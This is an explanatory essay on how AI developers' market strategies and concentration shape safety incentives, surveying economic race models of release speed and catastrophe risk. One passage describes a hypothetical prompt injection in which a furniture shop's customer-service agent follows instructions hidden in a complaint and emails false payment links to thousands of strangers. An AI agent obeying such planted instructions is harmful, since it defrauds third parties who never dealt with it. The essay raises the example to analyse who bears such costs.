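# Platform, vertical and component strategies among AI developers, and how market structure shapes safety incentives

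## The AI stack and the three strategies

AI developers are firms that train AI models and earn money from them, either by selling products themselves or by supplying other companies. They differ in how much of the finished product they own. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and puts them into its own search engine and email. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes models that anyone can download and build on. Apple controls the phones and app store through which many other firms' AI products reach people.

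These commercial arrangements affect safety through three outcomes: release pressure, safety investment and control over deployed agents. Release pressure is what a developer expects to gain by releasing sooner, or lose by waiting, because of its rivals. Safety investment is the money, computing power or staff a firm commits, or the delay it accepts, to lower the chance or size of harm from a system. Control over deployed agents is the ability to watch, restrict or stop them once they are in use. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or making purchases, with little step-by-step direction. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) observe that security experts who consider commerce at all have looked mainly at the race to release. They argue that a firm's choice of customers and the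 concentration of its market also matter.

### One agent, five layers

The AI stack is the set of layers that make up an AI product: chips, data centres, models, the software that turns a model into an agent, and distribution to users. In a hypothetical example of how these layers fit together, an online furniture shop sets up a customer-service agent that answers complaints, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $200. A customer writes that a table has arrived with a broken leg.

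The shop never buys chips, but part of what it spends ends up with the firms that design and make them. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates most of them. According to Gertz and Kilcrease, chip companies have so far taken the largest share of the revenue from the AI boom, and Nvidia's gross margin reached 75% in its 2025 financial year. Neither company normally sees the customer's message. If a chip is faulty, the data centre's owner has to replace it, and the shop has a short interruption at worst.

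A cloud company owns the chips and rents out time on them. Its machines process every word of the conversation, but contracts and encryption normally limit what its staff can read. The company reliably knows only how much computing each account used. An outage hurts both the shop and its customers, but the cloud company typically owes the shop a credit on its bill and owes the customers nothing.

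The next firm in the stack is the model maker, which trained the general-purpose model. If the shop uses the model through the maker's online service, the maker earns a fee for each unit of text and receives the customer's complaint, the shop's instructions and the model's reply, including any request to pay a refund. It cannot tell whether the table leg broke. If the shop instead runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, the maker gets neither a fee nor a record of the conversation. In both cases, if the model's reply includes a promise of a refund that the shop's policy forbids, the shop and the customer have to resolve the dispute.

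The harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and permissions, turning it into an agent. Here it connects the model to the order database and the payment system, and it enforces the $200 limit. The shop's own engineers may have written it, or the shop may pay a software vendor or the model maker for a ready-made one. Whoever operates the harness has the fullest view of the agent, because the harness records the messages, the model's requests and the payment system's responses. The shop can lose money if the limit is missing, and the agent can reveal the addresses of customers who never wrote to it if its database permissions are too broad.

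Finally, the complaint has to reach the agent through a channel such as the shop's website, a messaging app or an assistant on a phone. The channel's owner may charge the shop a fee or commission, or earn money from advertising. It knows who contacted whom, and it can read the messages unless they are end-to-end encrypted. If it lets someone impersonate the shop, customers lose money and trust the shop less.

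The shop in this story is the deployer, the firm that puts a model into a product or process and answers to its users. The customer has a contract with the deployer, but usually not with the firms further down the stack. Several of those firms see more, or could prevent more, than the customer would guess.

### Three strategies and a test

A platform strategy means running a product that other firms build on or reach users through, and setting the terms on which they do so. A vertical strategy means owning several successive layers of the stack, so that one firm makes the model, builds the product and reaches the user. A component strategy means selling one part, such as a model, a chip or a safety filter, to firms that build the finished product.

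The three strategies usually differ in who sets the terms for other firms, who owns the adjacent layers, and who deals with the end user. If the furniture shop buys access to a model and builds everything else, the model maker is selling a component, because it owns one layer and another firm deals with the customer. If the shop instead offers its agent inside a popular AI assistant, whose owner decides which shops appear and what their agents may do, that owner is running a platform. If the owner handles shopping and complaints itself, with its own model, harness and app, its strategy is vertical.

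Components and platforms are the hardest to tell apart, because both are supplied under contract. A platform's terms govern what other firms may build on it and how they reach their users, and its owner can change those terms after they have built. By that standard, a model sold online under a detailed usage policy is partly a platform, while a downloaded model is much less so. A vertical strategy can also be partial, as when a firm owns everything from the model to the user but rents its computing power.

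The test therefore works better on a line of business than on a whole company. The table applies it to eight firms as of late 2026. The last column is a judgement about each firm's main strategy, and it is a close call for Anthropic and Microsoft.

| Firm | Sets terms for others through | Layers it owns | Faces end users through | Main strategy, with others it mixes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Cloud, Android | Chips, data centres, models, products | Search, email, Gemini | Vertical; also platform and component |
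| OpenAI | Custom versions of ChatGPT | Models, harness, products | ChatGPT | Vertical from the model up; also component and platform |
| Anthropic | Usage terms for its models | Models, harness, products | Claude | Component; also vertical |
| Microsoft | Cloud, Windows | Data centres, software, some models | Office software | Platform; also vertical |
| Meta | Social networks | Data centres, models, products | Facebook, Instagram | Vertical; also component |
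| Apple | App store, operating systems | Device chips, devices, some models | iPhone | Platform; also vertical |
| Nvidia | CUDA software | Chip design, some models | Seldom, in AI | Component; also platform |
| DeepSeek | Little, once users download a model | Models, a planned data centre | Its own chatbot | Component; also vertical |

Google comes closest to being a purely vertical firm. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to the chips it designs itself, called TPUs. But Google also supplies its competitors. It rents computing power to Anthropic, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* anticipated that it would sell TPUs to outside customers, including Anthropic, during 2026. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese-language report from August, describes Google and Amazon as already selling their chips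 to third parties.

OpenAI and Anthropic resemble each other more than the table suggests. Both sell models to deployers, both have popular products of their own, and neither owns most of the computing power it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud firm CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Microsoft, once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, renegotiated its deal with OpenAI in April 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* records that OpenAI no longer receives a share of the revenue when Microsoft hosts its models, which presumably gives OpenAI a stronger reason to reach customers directly.

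Microsoft's in-house models appear to be well behind Google's, but its cloud hosts models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the makers of open-weight models, so it can earn money whichever of them succeeds. Meta has no cloud business. It uses its computing power largely for its own models and for choosing the posts and advertisements that people see, and it rents additional capacity from Google and CoreWeave. Meta is also in the component business, because it began releasing the weights of its Llama models for free in 2023.

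Nvidia sells a component, but its CUDA software makes that component hard to replace. Koh (2026) points out in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* that a company that builds on CUDA ties its code to Nvidia's hardware. Switching is a nuisance even when a rival's chip is cheaper or faster. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, and Gertz and Kilcrease report that OpenAI committed to buying Nvidia chips as part of the deal. The layers of the stack are therefore more closely connected than ownership alone suggests.

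Since 2024, several firms have changed which layers of the AI stack they own, mostly by adding more. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) mapped 25 companies by layer and placed Anthropic in only one, as a model developer. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic received 2% of world spending on cloud infrastructure services, and SpaceX, which had bought the model maker xAI earlier that year, received 3%, according to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). OpenAI is developing a chip with the American company Broadcom, according to Huxiu. DeepSeek is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia and plans to fill it with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, Koh reports. Google, by contrast, is now selling chips that it used to keep for itself.

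### Why few firms make frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and only a handful of firms make them. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) attributes this to the structure of costs. A model maker pays a large fixed cost to train a general model, a smaller fixed cost to adapt it to each new use, and little to answer each request.

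In symbols, let F be the cost of the initial training, A the cost of one adaptation, n the number of uses, q the number of requests and c the cost of answering one. Total cost is then F + nA + cq, and the average cost of a request is

(F + nA) / q + c.

The first term shrinks as q grows, so the firm with the most requests has the lowest average cost. This effect is called economies of scale. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $630 million for training Google's first Gemini model. That sum adds 63 cents to the average cost of a request if the model serves one billion requests, and less than a cent if it serves a hundred billion.

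Economies of scope come from n, the number of uses. A single company can train one model and adapt it for furniture shops, hospitals and law firms, paying the training cost F once. If a separate company trained an equally costly model for each use, they would pay nF in total, so the single company saves (n − 1)F. The saving is smaller wherever a cheap, specialised model would do the job, which is one of the main limits on the argument.

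Cost structure also explains how a market can be fiercely competitive and still tend towards few firms. In early 2024 Korinek and Vipra saw OpenAI and Google charging prices that barely covered the cost of answering requests. They compared this to Bertrand competition, in which rivals undercut each other until price equals the cost of one more sale. That price leaves nothing to pay for F, so someone has to keep funding the losses, or some firms drop out, or the survivors find a way to charge more. Their later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, finds fierce competition among the leaders but warns that the market could still tip towards one of them. Early leaders have advantages that may grow with time, including stocks of chips and data, and customers who find it costly to switch. An AI system that could improve itself without human help would widen a lead further.

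Imitation, however, is quick. "Fast followers" such as DeepSeek train models at a fraction of the leaders' cost. Some may owe part of their progress to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, in this case a competitor's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say they have caught Chinese companies doing this in breach of their terms. Gertz and Kilcrease say it is unclear how much the followers depend on distillation. If they depend on it heavily, countermeasures begun by the labs and the White House could slow them down. Otherwise, the leaders will struggle to recover F before a cheap substitute arrives, and may invest less in the next model.

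Open weights also lower the barrier to entry for deployers. Gertz and Kilcrease cite an analysis in which open-weight models hold about 30% of the market and cost roughly 90% less than comparable closed models. They also describe a possible future in which most customers settle for "good enough" AI, with about 80% of frontier performance at about 10% of the price, which would suit a business like the furniture shop.

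Deployers can also buy from several suppliers. The large clouds host models from competing labs, so the shop could send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Changing models still takes some work, because the shop has to retest its harness with each one. It is not yet clear whether customers will stay loyal to a model and change applications, or stay with an application whose vendor swaps the underlying model. The model maker has much less pricing power in the second case.

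On balance, the evidence fits the two-tier market that Korinek and Vipra predicted, with a few firms at the frontier and many others behind them, but it fits less well with the idea that early leaders keep their positions. Their table from February 2024 had OpenAI and Google far ahead on a test of general knowledge, with the start-up Inflection fourth and Anthropic sixth. Two years later, Gertz and Kilcrease name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the leaders and do not mention Inflection among the contenders. The leading group has stayed small but its membership has changed, roughly as one would expect if the fixed cost keeps most firms out but does not protect the ones already in.

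### How concentrated each layer is

Published figures for Nvidia's share of the chip market vary widely. Huxiu gives about 90% of AI accelerators, and the industry estimates that Koh quotes are around 80% of high-end data-centre chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) says Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power. Gertz and Kilcrease, drawing on Epoch AI's data, estimate that all other designers together held about a third of the market at the end of 2025. The lower figures for Nvidia probably reflect the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, which makes them a better guide to who controls the world's computing power. The higher figures are closer to the market that a start-up faces when it needs to buy chips.

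Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. It reaches 10,000 for a monopoly, and American merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Nvidia's share alone contributes 3,600 points at 60% and 6,400 at 80%, so the chip layer is above the threshold on any of these estimates.

Data centres are less concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 26%, 19% and 16% of cloud infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy figures reported by Haranas. Their combined share was 61%, compared with 62% a year earlier, with Amazon losing three points and Google gaining three. The full list of shares gives a concentration index of about 1,360, which is moderate. However, these figures cover all cloud services, and ownership of AI chips is more concentrated.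 Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Frontier developers did not use most of the world's AI computing power as of May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), though OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares may grow fast.

For models, a count of firms is more reliable than any market share. Three American labs are at the frontier, several other labs are close behind, and open-weight models account for perhaps 30% of use. Older market shares are of little help now. In 2023, products running on OpenAI's models took 69% of spending on generative AI, but the market was then worth about $3 billion. The layers nearest the user are the most fragmented. Gertz and Kilcrease describe the applications layer as still fluid, with separate groups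 of companies competing in law, robotics and other fields while model developers also sell their own applications.

### Harm that neither side pays for

When the furniture shop's agent refunds the wrong person, the shop notices and complains to its suppliers, or finds new ones. Ordinary commerce handles such failures fairly well, but it deals badly with external harm, which is harm to third parties that neither the seller nor the buyer has to pay for.

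Suppose a fraudster sends the agent a complaint with instructions hidden in it, and the agent follows them by emailing a false payment link to thousands of strangers. They lose money, and most will never trace the loss to the shop, let alone to the model maker. A guardrail could have blocked the message, but Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that guardrails take up 5% to 16% of the computing cost of running leading models.

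Suppose the shop spends $1 million a year running its agent, and a safeguard would add 10%, or $100,000. The safeguard would reduce expected losses by $40,000 a year for the shop and $400,000 for strangers. (Apart from the reported range for guardrails, the numbers are made up.) The total benefit of $440,000 exceeds the $100,000 cost, but a shop that counts only its own losses will turn the safeguard down. The model maker could build it in for every deployer at once, but would then have to absorb the cost or raise its price. If it raised its price, the shop could move to a competitor that hadn't added the safeguard.

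## How the number of rivals affects speed: the economic models

Competition can also discourage caution before an AI developer has sold anything, because a rival may release first while the developer is still testing. Economists have built several models of this race, and most of them imply that more rivals make it faster and more dangerous. A few imply the opposite under some conditions, depending largely on how risk adds up across firms. All of this work is theoretical. Any numbers the models use for AI come from scenarios and assumptions, and nobody has estimated them from developers' behaviour.

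### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) sets out the argument that much of the later work builds on. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution lowers a team's chance of finishing first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

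A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If all teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The two are equal when s = μ/(en), and the probability of disaster is then

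1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least en. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. A team with many rivals is less likely to be the winner whose disaster it has to worry about, while the gain from cutting a corner stays the same. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

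Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. If every team can see every other team's capability, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, which is very few when the second team is close behind. In the example, the risk with two teams rises from 50% to 67%.

If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and a large field seldom has a weak winner. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the formula gives a risk of about 2% for two teams and 0.5% for five. But when μ is low, meaning that risk-taking matters more than skill, extra teams still increase the risk.

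### Splitting the same resources among more firms

In that model, each team chooses its level of safety once, and no team has a budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds budgets. Its firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

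If more firms split the same total resources, such as chips and engineers, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The industry as a whole then puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Firms keep racing above that size, even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it is in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

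In a hypothetical example, four firms are racing and a fifth is deciding whether to join. Winning is worth $10 billion, and a catastrophe would cost each of the five $100 billion. If the fifth firm stays out, the chance of catastrophe is 20%, so it expects to lose $20 billion. If it joins, the chance rises to 21%, but it has a one-in-five chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss is then $21 billion minus about $1.6 billion in expected winnings, or $19.4 billion. Joining is therefore the better choice, although the firm would still expect to lose about $13 billion even if it were sure to win barring a catastrophe.

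Tan's *The Suicide Region* examines the same puzzle for governments. The United States and China are both accelerating, although standard theory predicts that an investor facing extreme uncertainty will wait.

The effect of limiting computing power also depends on the critical market size. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. In a market with few firms, extra resources can allow more safety work as well as more speed, so limiting chips could increase the risk. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. According to UChicago Harris, a cautious public project could also help by encouraging private developers to be more careful.

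### The hurdle for one more month of delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the incentive to win the prize from the risk that each lab imposes on the others. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A slower lab arrives later but knows more about safety at each level of capability.

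Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred already. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which means the probability of a catastrophe is about 11%. The "value of a month", V, is the cumulative hazard that the industry avoids if every lab takes one more month.

Four other quantities matter. N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses with each month of delay. Each lab has a business worth B whoever wins, and the winner also gets a prize Π. The prize's share of the total is π = Π/(Π + NB). κ measures how decisive a head start is. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by e^κ, where e is now the mathematical constant.

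Consider a lab that could arrive one month earlier while its rivals stay as they are. It accounts for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so its haste adds V/N. On the other side, it gets its payoff a month sooner, which is worth r, and its chance of winning the prize improves. When all labs are level, each has a chance of 1/N, and a month's lead raises that by about κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). Multiplying by the prize Π, and dividing by what the lab already expects to have, Π/N + B, gives a proportional gain of κ(N − 1)π/N. The lab stops speeding up when the added hazard equals the total gain:

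V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the lab's hurdle. The lab will accept another month of delay only if the hazard avoided is worth at least that much. Under a common rule, which binds every competing lab, the hurdle is just r, because all the labs move together and no lab's odds change. The calculation also includes the whole hazard.

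Gan uses N = 3, r = 0.25% a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. Nr is therefore 0.75%, and the contest term is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. They add up to a hurdle of about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Changing the number of labs also changes π, because the same prize is compared with a different number of businesses.

| Labs | π | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
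|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95%, the maximum | 14.6 months | 81% |

The common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff would cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power, nearly halting it. This would stretch the takeoff period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

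These numbers are illustrative, as Gan acknowledges. Gan assumes the 50% research share for three labs, then picks the value of κ that makes it an equilibrium. This assumption partly builds in the large contest term, because discounting and shared risk are too small to explain a share that high, so κ has to account for the rest. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

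Gan also reworks the model with a full-speed risk of 25%. Labs still race faster than a common rule would allow, but their hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. The common rule now lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 points before.

The contest also explains less of that difference when full-speed risk is lower. In the 75% case, removing the contest alone closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule. If each lab already counts all the hazard its own research adds, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two forces amplify each other. A lab that ignores most of its hazard has less reason to give up a gain from speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, but this falls to 44%, less than half, when full-speed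 risk is 25%.

No value of κ fits the assumed research share if the full-speed risk is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, though the respondents were not asked to assume a full-speed takeoff. The direction of the result is more robust than any of the multiples.

### Why an extra rival does not always add danger

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, concluded instead that two rivals can be the worst case. Polborn also co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, so the conflict between the two papers comes from their assumptions.

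In Polborn's earlier model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a contest for a prize. If the loosest player crosses an unknown danger threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Anyone more careful than the loosest rival gives up strength without making the world safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level of looseness. The player who wants the prize most determines how low that level can be.

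In Polborn's model, a player's loss in a catastrophe is the same however many others there are, but the gain from one more reckless step shrinks as the field grows, because a small advantage is less likely to beat everyone. Polborn works through a case in which the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. If the contest strongly favours the strongest player, the chance of catastrophe in the best equilibrium is 42% with two players, 39% with three and 21% with ten. A single developer would be safer than any of these groups, since it has nobody to beat. When there are rivals, it is also always an equilibrium for every player to be completely reckless.

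The disagreement centers on how much risk a newcomer brings. In Gan's main version, the industry's total hazard at a given research share stays the same when a lab joins, so each lab is responsible for a smaller part of the hazard and takes less account of it. In another version, each lab brings a fixed hazard of its own. The hurdle then hardly changes, at about 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. The chance of catastrophe still rises in the cases Gan calculates, even where each lab races no harder, because more labs are producing hazard.

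So the effect of a fourth lab depends partly on whether the labs share the same risk or have separate risks, a technical question that market structure alone doesn't settle. In Polborn's model, all labs are making the same gamble on whether a kind of AI is safe, so a fourth lab doesn't add a new gamble. If each lab can fail in its own way, a fourth adds another chance of disaster.

### Publishing everything, slowing alone and slowing together

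In Gan's model, the race would disappear without any rule if every lab published all its capability findings immediately. All labs would then work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the contest term would vanish. Each lab's research would also bring forward everyone's arrival and add to everyone's hazard in the same proportion. A lab weighing its own contribution would therefore compare the full hazard with the full benefit of an earlier date, and the hurdle would fall to r, as under a common rule.

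Real releases fall far short of this. A lab that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to race again. Foreign rivals, which the economic model leaves out, could also read the findings. Publishing an AI model's weights does not fully reveal how its developer trained it. The economic model also includes no separate cost of contributing research. In practice, quick imitation already makes it harder for leaders to recover the cost of training, and complete publication would presumably make it harder still.

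One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does, because its rivals still create hazards of their own and still compete with each other. If one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its capability research to the common rule's level, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from applying the same limit to all three.

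Rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if the prize is large enough that Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and by speeding up if Π/B is smaller. In Gan's baseline, the two are equal. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments. In their model, a firm that convincingly promises to move cautiously can lead its competitors to slow down too, leaving all of them better off. In both models, the value of a promise depends on how other firms respond, but neither provides evidence about how real labs would respond.

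In Gan's model, more safety work is a poor substitute for a limit on speed. If every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, racing labs raise their capability research to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, compared with 4% if the labs also followed a common rule on speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, calls for safety controls and audits but does not address speed, so it would leave the hurdle unchanged.

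### Releasing too early and waiting too long

The models so far concern the development of very powerful AI, while *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies something closer to an ordinary product launch. Two firms each have a finished AI system and must decide whether to release it now or test it first. Each system is unsafe with probability λ. A firm alone in the market earns a profit of 1 per period from a safe system, while an unsafe system costs its maker a liability L. Releasing a system reveals whether it is safe. A firm that waits can run a private beta test, which catches an unsafe system with probability β.

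A firm that releases alone and turns out to have a safe system gets a first-mover advantage, which is a market share k of more than half in the next period. The two firms' systems may also have related faults, for instance because both firms use similar methods.

When testing is perfect, the expected one-period profit from releasing now is (1 − λ) − λL. If that is negative, the firms would do best collectively by waiting for the test. But a firm that releases first expects a gain next period equal to the probability that both systems are safe, multiplied by (k − 1/2) and by the weight the firm puts on the future.

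Suppose, with invented values, that λ is 20%, L is 4.5, the systems are either both safe or both unsafe, and the future counts as much as the present. Releasing now loses 0.1 on average. If k is 0.7, the gain from going first is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, so each firm releases early whatever the other does. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

At k = 0.6 the gain is 0.08, too small to justify releasing first alone. If the rival is also releasing, the two split the market and the first-period loss, so each loses only 0.05. That is less than the gain, so releasing is worthwhile. Each firm therefore does what it expects the other to do, and either both wait or both release. Choi and colleagues describe joint release as driven by fear of missing out. At k = 0.55 the gain is 0.04, and each firm waits whatever it expects the other to do.

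Correlated faults make racing more likely because they raise the probability that both systems are safe, which is when a head start is valuable. If the faults in the example were independent, both systems would be safe only 64% of the time, and it would take a larger first-mover advantage to start a race.

The same relationship can also make firms too slow. When faults are closely related and testing is poor, a firm can learn a lot by waiting to see what happens to its rival's customers. Suppose λ is 26%, L is still 4.5, testing catches 75% of unsafe systems, k is 0.6 and the two systems again share their faults. A firm that releases alone can expect 0.01 over the two periods, while the rival that waits gets 0.30. If both wait and rely on their own tests, each gets 0.11. Each would get about 0.16 if both released, but each does better by waiting whatever the other does, so neither releases.

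"Too slow" here means slower than would maximize the firms' joint profit. Early release can still be a mistake if the harm to society is much larger than the liability. Choi and colleagues find that waiting is usually best when potential harm is large. They also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does more damage, which is reasonable for a faulty customer-service agent but much less so for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

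Liability can correct part of the problem. If the total harm to society is D and consumers gain C for every 1 of profit, the firms' joint incentives match society's when liability, L, equals D/(1 + C). For example, if consumers gain as much as the firms do, the firms should pay for half the harm. Full liability would make them too cautious, because they would bear all the harm and receive only half the benefit. Even with liability set correctly, each firm still has an incentive to enter the market before the other, so Choi and colleagues see a case for direct regulation based on risk.

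### When two firms can hold back together

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a constant research share, so it cannot speed up in response to a rival. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race). A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

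"Pacing" means moving along the threshold at speed g. A firm that has gone too far ahead can pause until safety catches up. A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at the smaller rate β with its rival's.

Compare the growth of profits with the hazard. If both firms race when they could have paced together, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is below that figure, racing pays better even for the two of them jointly, and pacing cannot last. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − g)α. When the hazard is above that larger figure, slowing down is worthwhile even alone, and an unconditional race cannot last. In between, both outcomes are stable. Each firm paces if it expects the other to pace, and races if it expects a race. (The comparison is exact for a constant hazard. Fudenberg and Koh convert a rising hazard into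 an equivalent constant one.)

The two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 per unit of time when α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5. They fall to 0.1 and 0.2 if safety research moves at 0.9 of full speed. Faster safety research therefore makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms gain less by moving faster than it does. Patience has a similar effect when the hazard rises with distance above the threshold.

Two firms can therefore hold back without government intervention if the danger threatens enough of their own profits, while a smaller threat to those profits leads them to race. They would also race if the risk were small for them but large for everyone else, which is the problem of external harm again on a larger scale. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took social losses into account.

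Hidden progress makes restraint harder. Suppose a firm's internal models become visible to its rival only when it deploys them, after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of (1 − g) times the length of the lag, and the rival's later response cannot remove that lead. In the middle range of risk, pacing therefore works only up to a maximum lag. With the parameters above, a discount rate of 3 per unit of time and a constant hazard of 0.6, the formula gives a maximum of about 0.09 units. At a hazard of 0.9, the maximum is about 0.61. Pacing works at any lag if the hazard is high enough for a firm to slow down alone, and at no lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff.

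Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a lab could shorten the lag by tracking models before deployment. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information increases danger. The difference is probably due to timing. In the Armstrong model, teams set their safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages them to cut corners. When firms can respond to each other, the same knowledge lets each make its restraint conditional on the other's.

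### Testing the premises

Most of these arguments hold only if the first firm to arrive wins a large prize, safety work slows development, and a disaster hurts every firm. How well each premise fits a developer depends on what it sells and to whom.

In Gan's model, the size of the prize strongly affects how much labs invest in capability research. If a head start were half as decisive, labs would put 8% of their computing power into that research, down from 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. Choi and colleagues give two reasons why an advantage might last: users generate data that improves the model, and an agent that has learned a customer's habits is hard to leave. They also cite work suggesting that the data advantage is weaker where rivals can get similar data or where the gains from more data soon level off. The turnover among leading labs since 2024 is also evidence against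 a permanent advantage.

The premise fits a platform strategy best. Firms that build on a platform would have to rebuild if they left, so an early lead can last. The premise fits a component strategy less well where deployers can change suppliers easily. A furniture shop that switches to a better model this month can switch back next month, so the seller has a constant reason to keep up but little reason to treat any single release as decisive. Nvidia is an exception among component sellers because of its CUDA software.

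A vertical strategy could either increase or reduce the pressure to release quickly. A firm that already owns a popular phone or search engine can release late and still reach its users, while a newer firm still trying to build a direct relationship with users has more to lose by waiting. This is an inference from the models, none of which includes a firm's existing distribution.

Safety work most directly slows a developer with a fixed stock of chips. In Gan's model, serving customers, capability research and safety research all use the same computing power, which fairly describes a vertical firm that trains its own models and serves its own users. Owning more of the stack may ease this constraint, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result implies that extra resources also make AGI arrive sooner.

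The trade-off is weaker for a component seller whose product is a safeguard, such as a filter for harmful requests. The seller earns money from safety, and faster work on the filter may also be faster work on safety. Model sellers and platform owners can also gain from safety if their customers demand it, but Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoff, so labs in the model cannot gain this way. The assumed trade-off is most plausible for precautions that customers cannot see or do not value.

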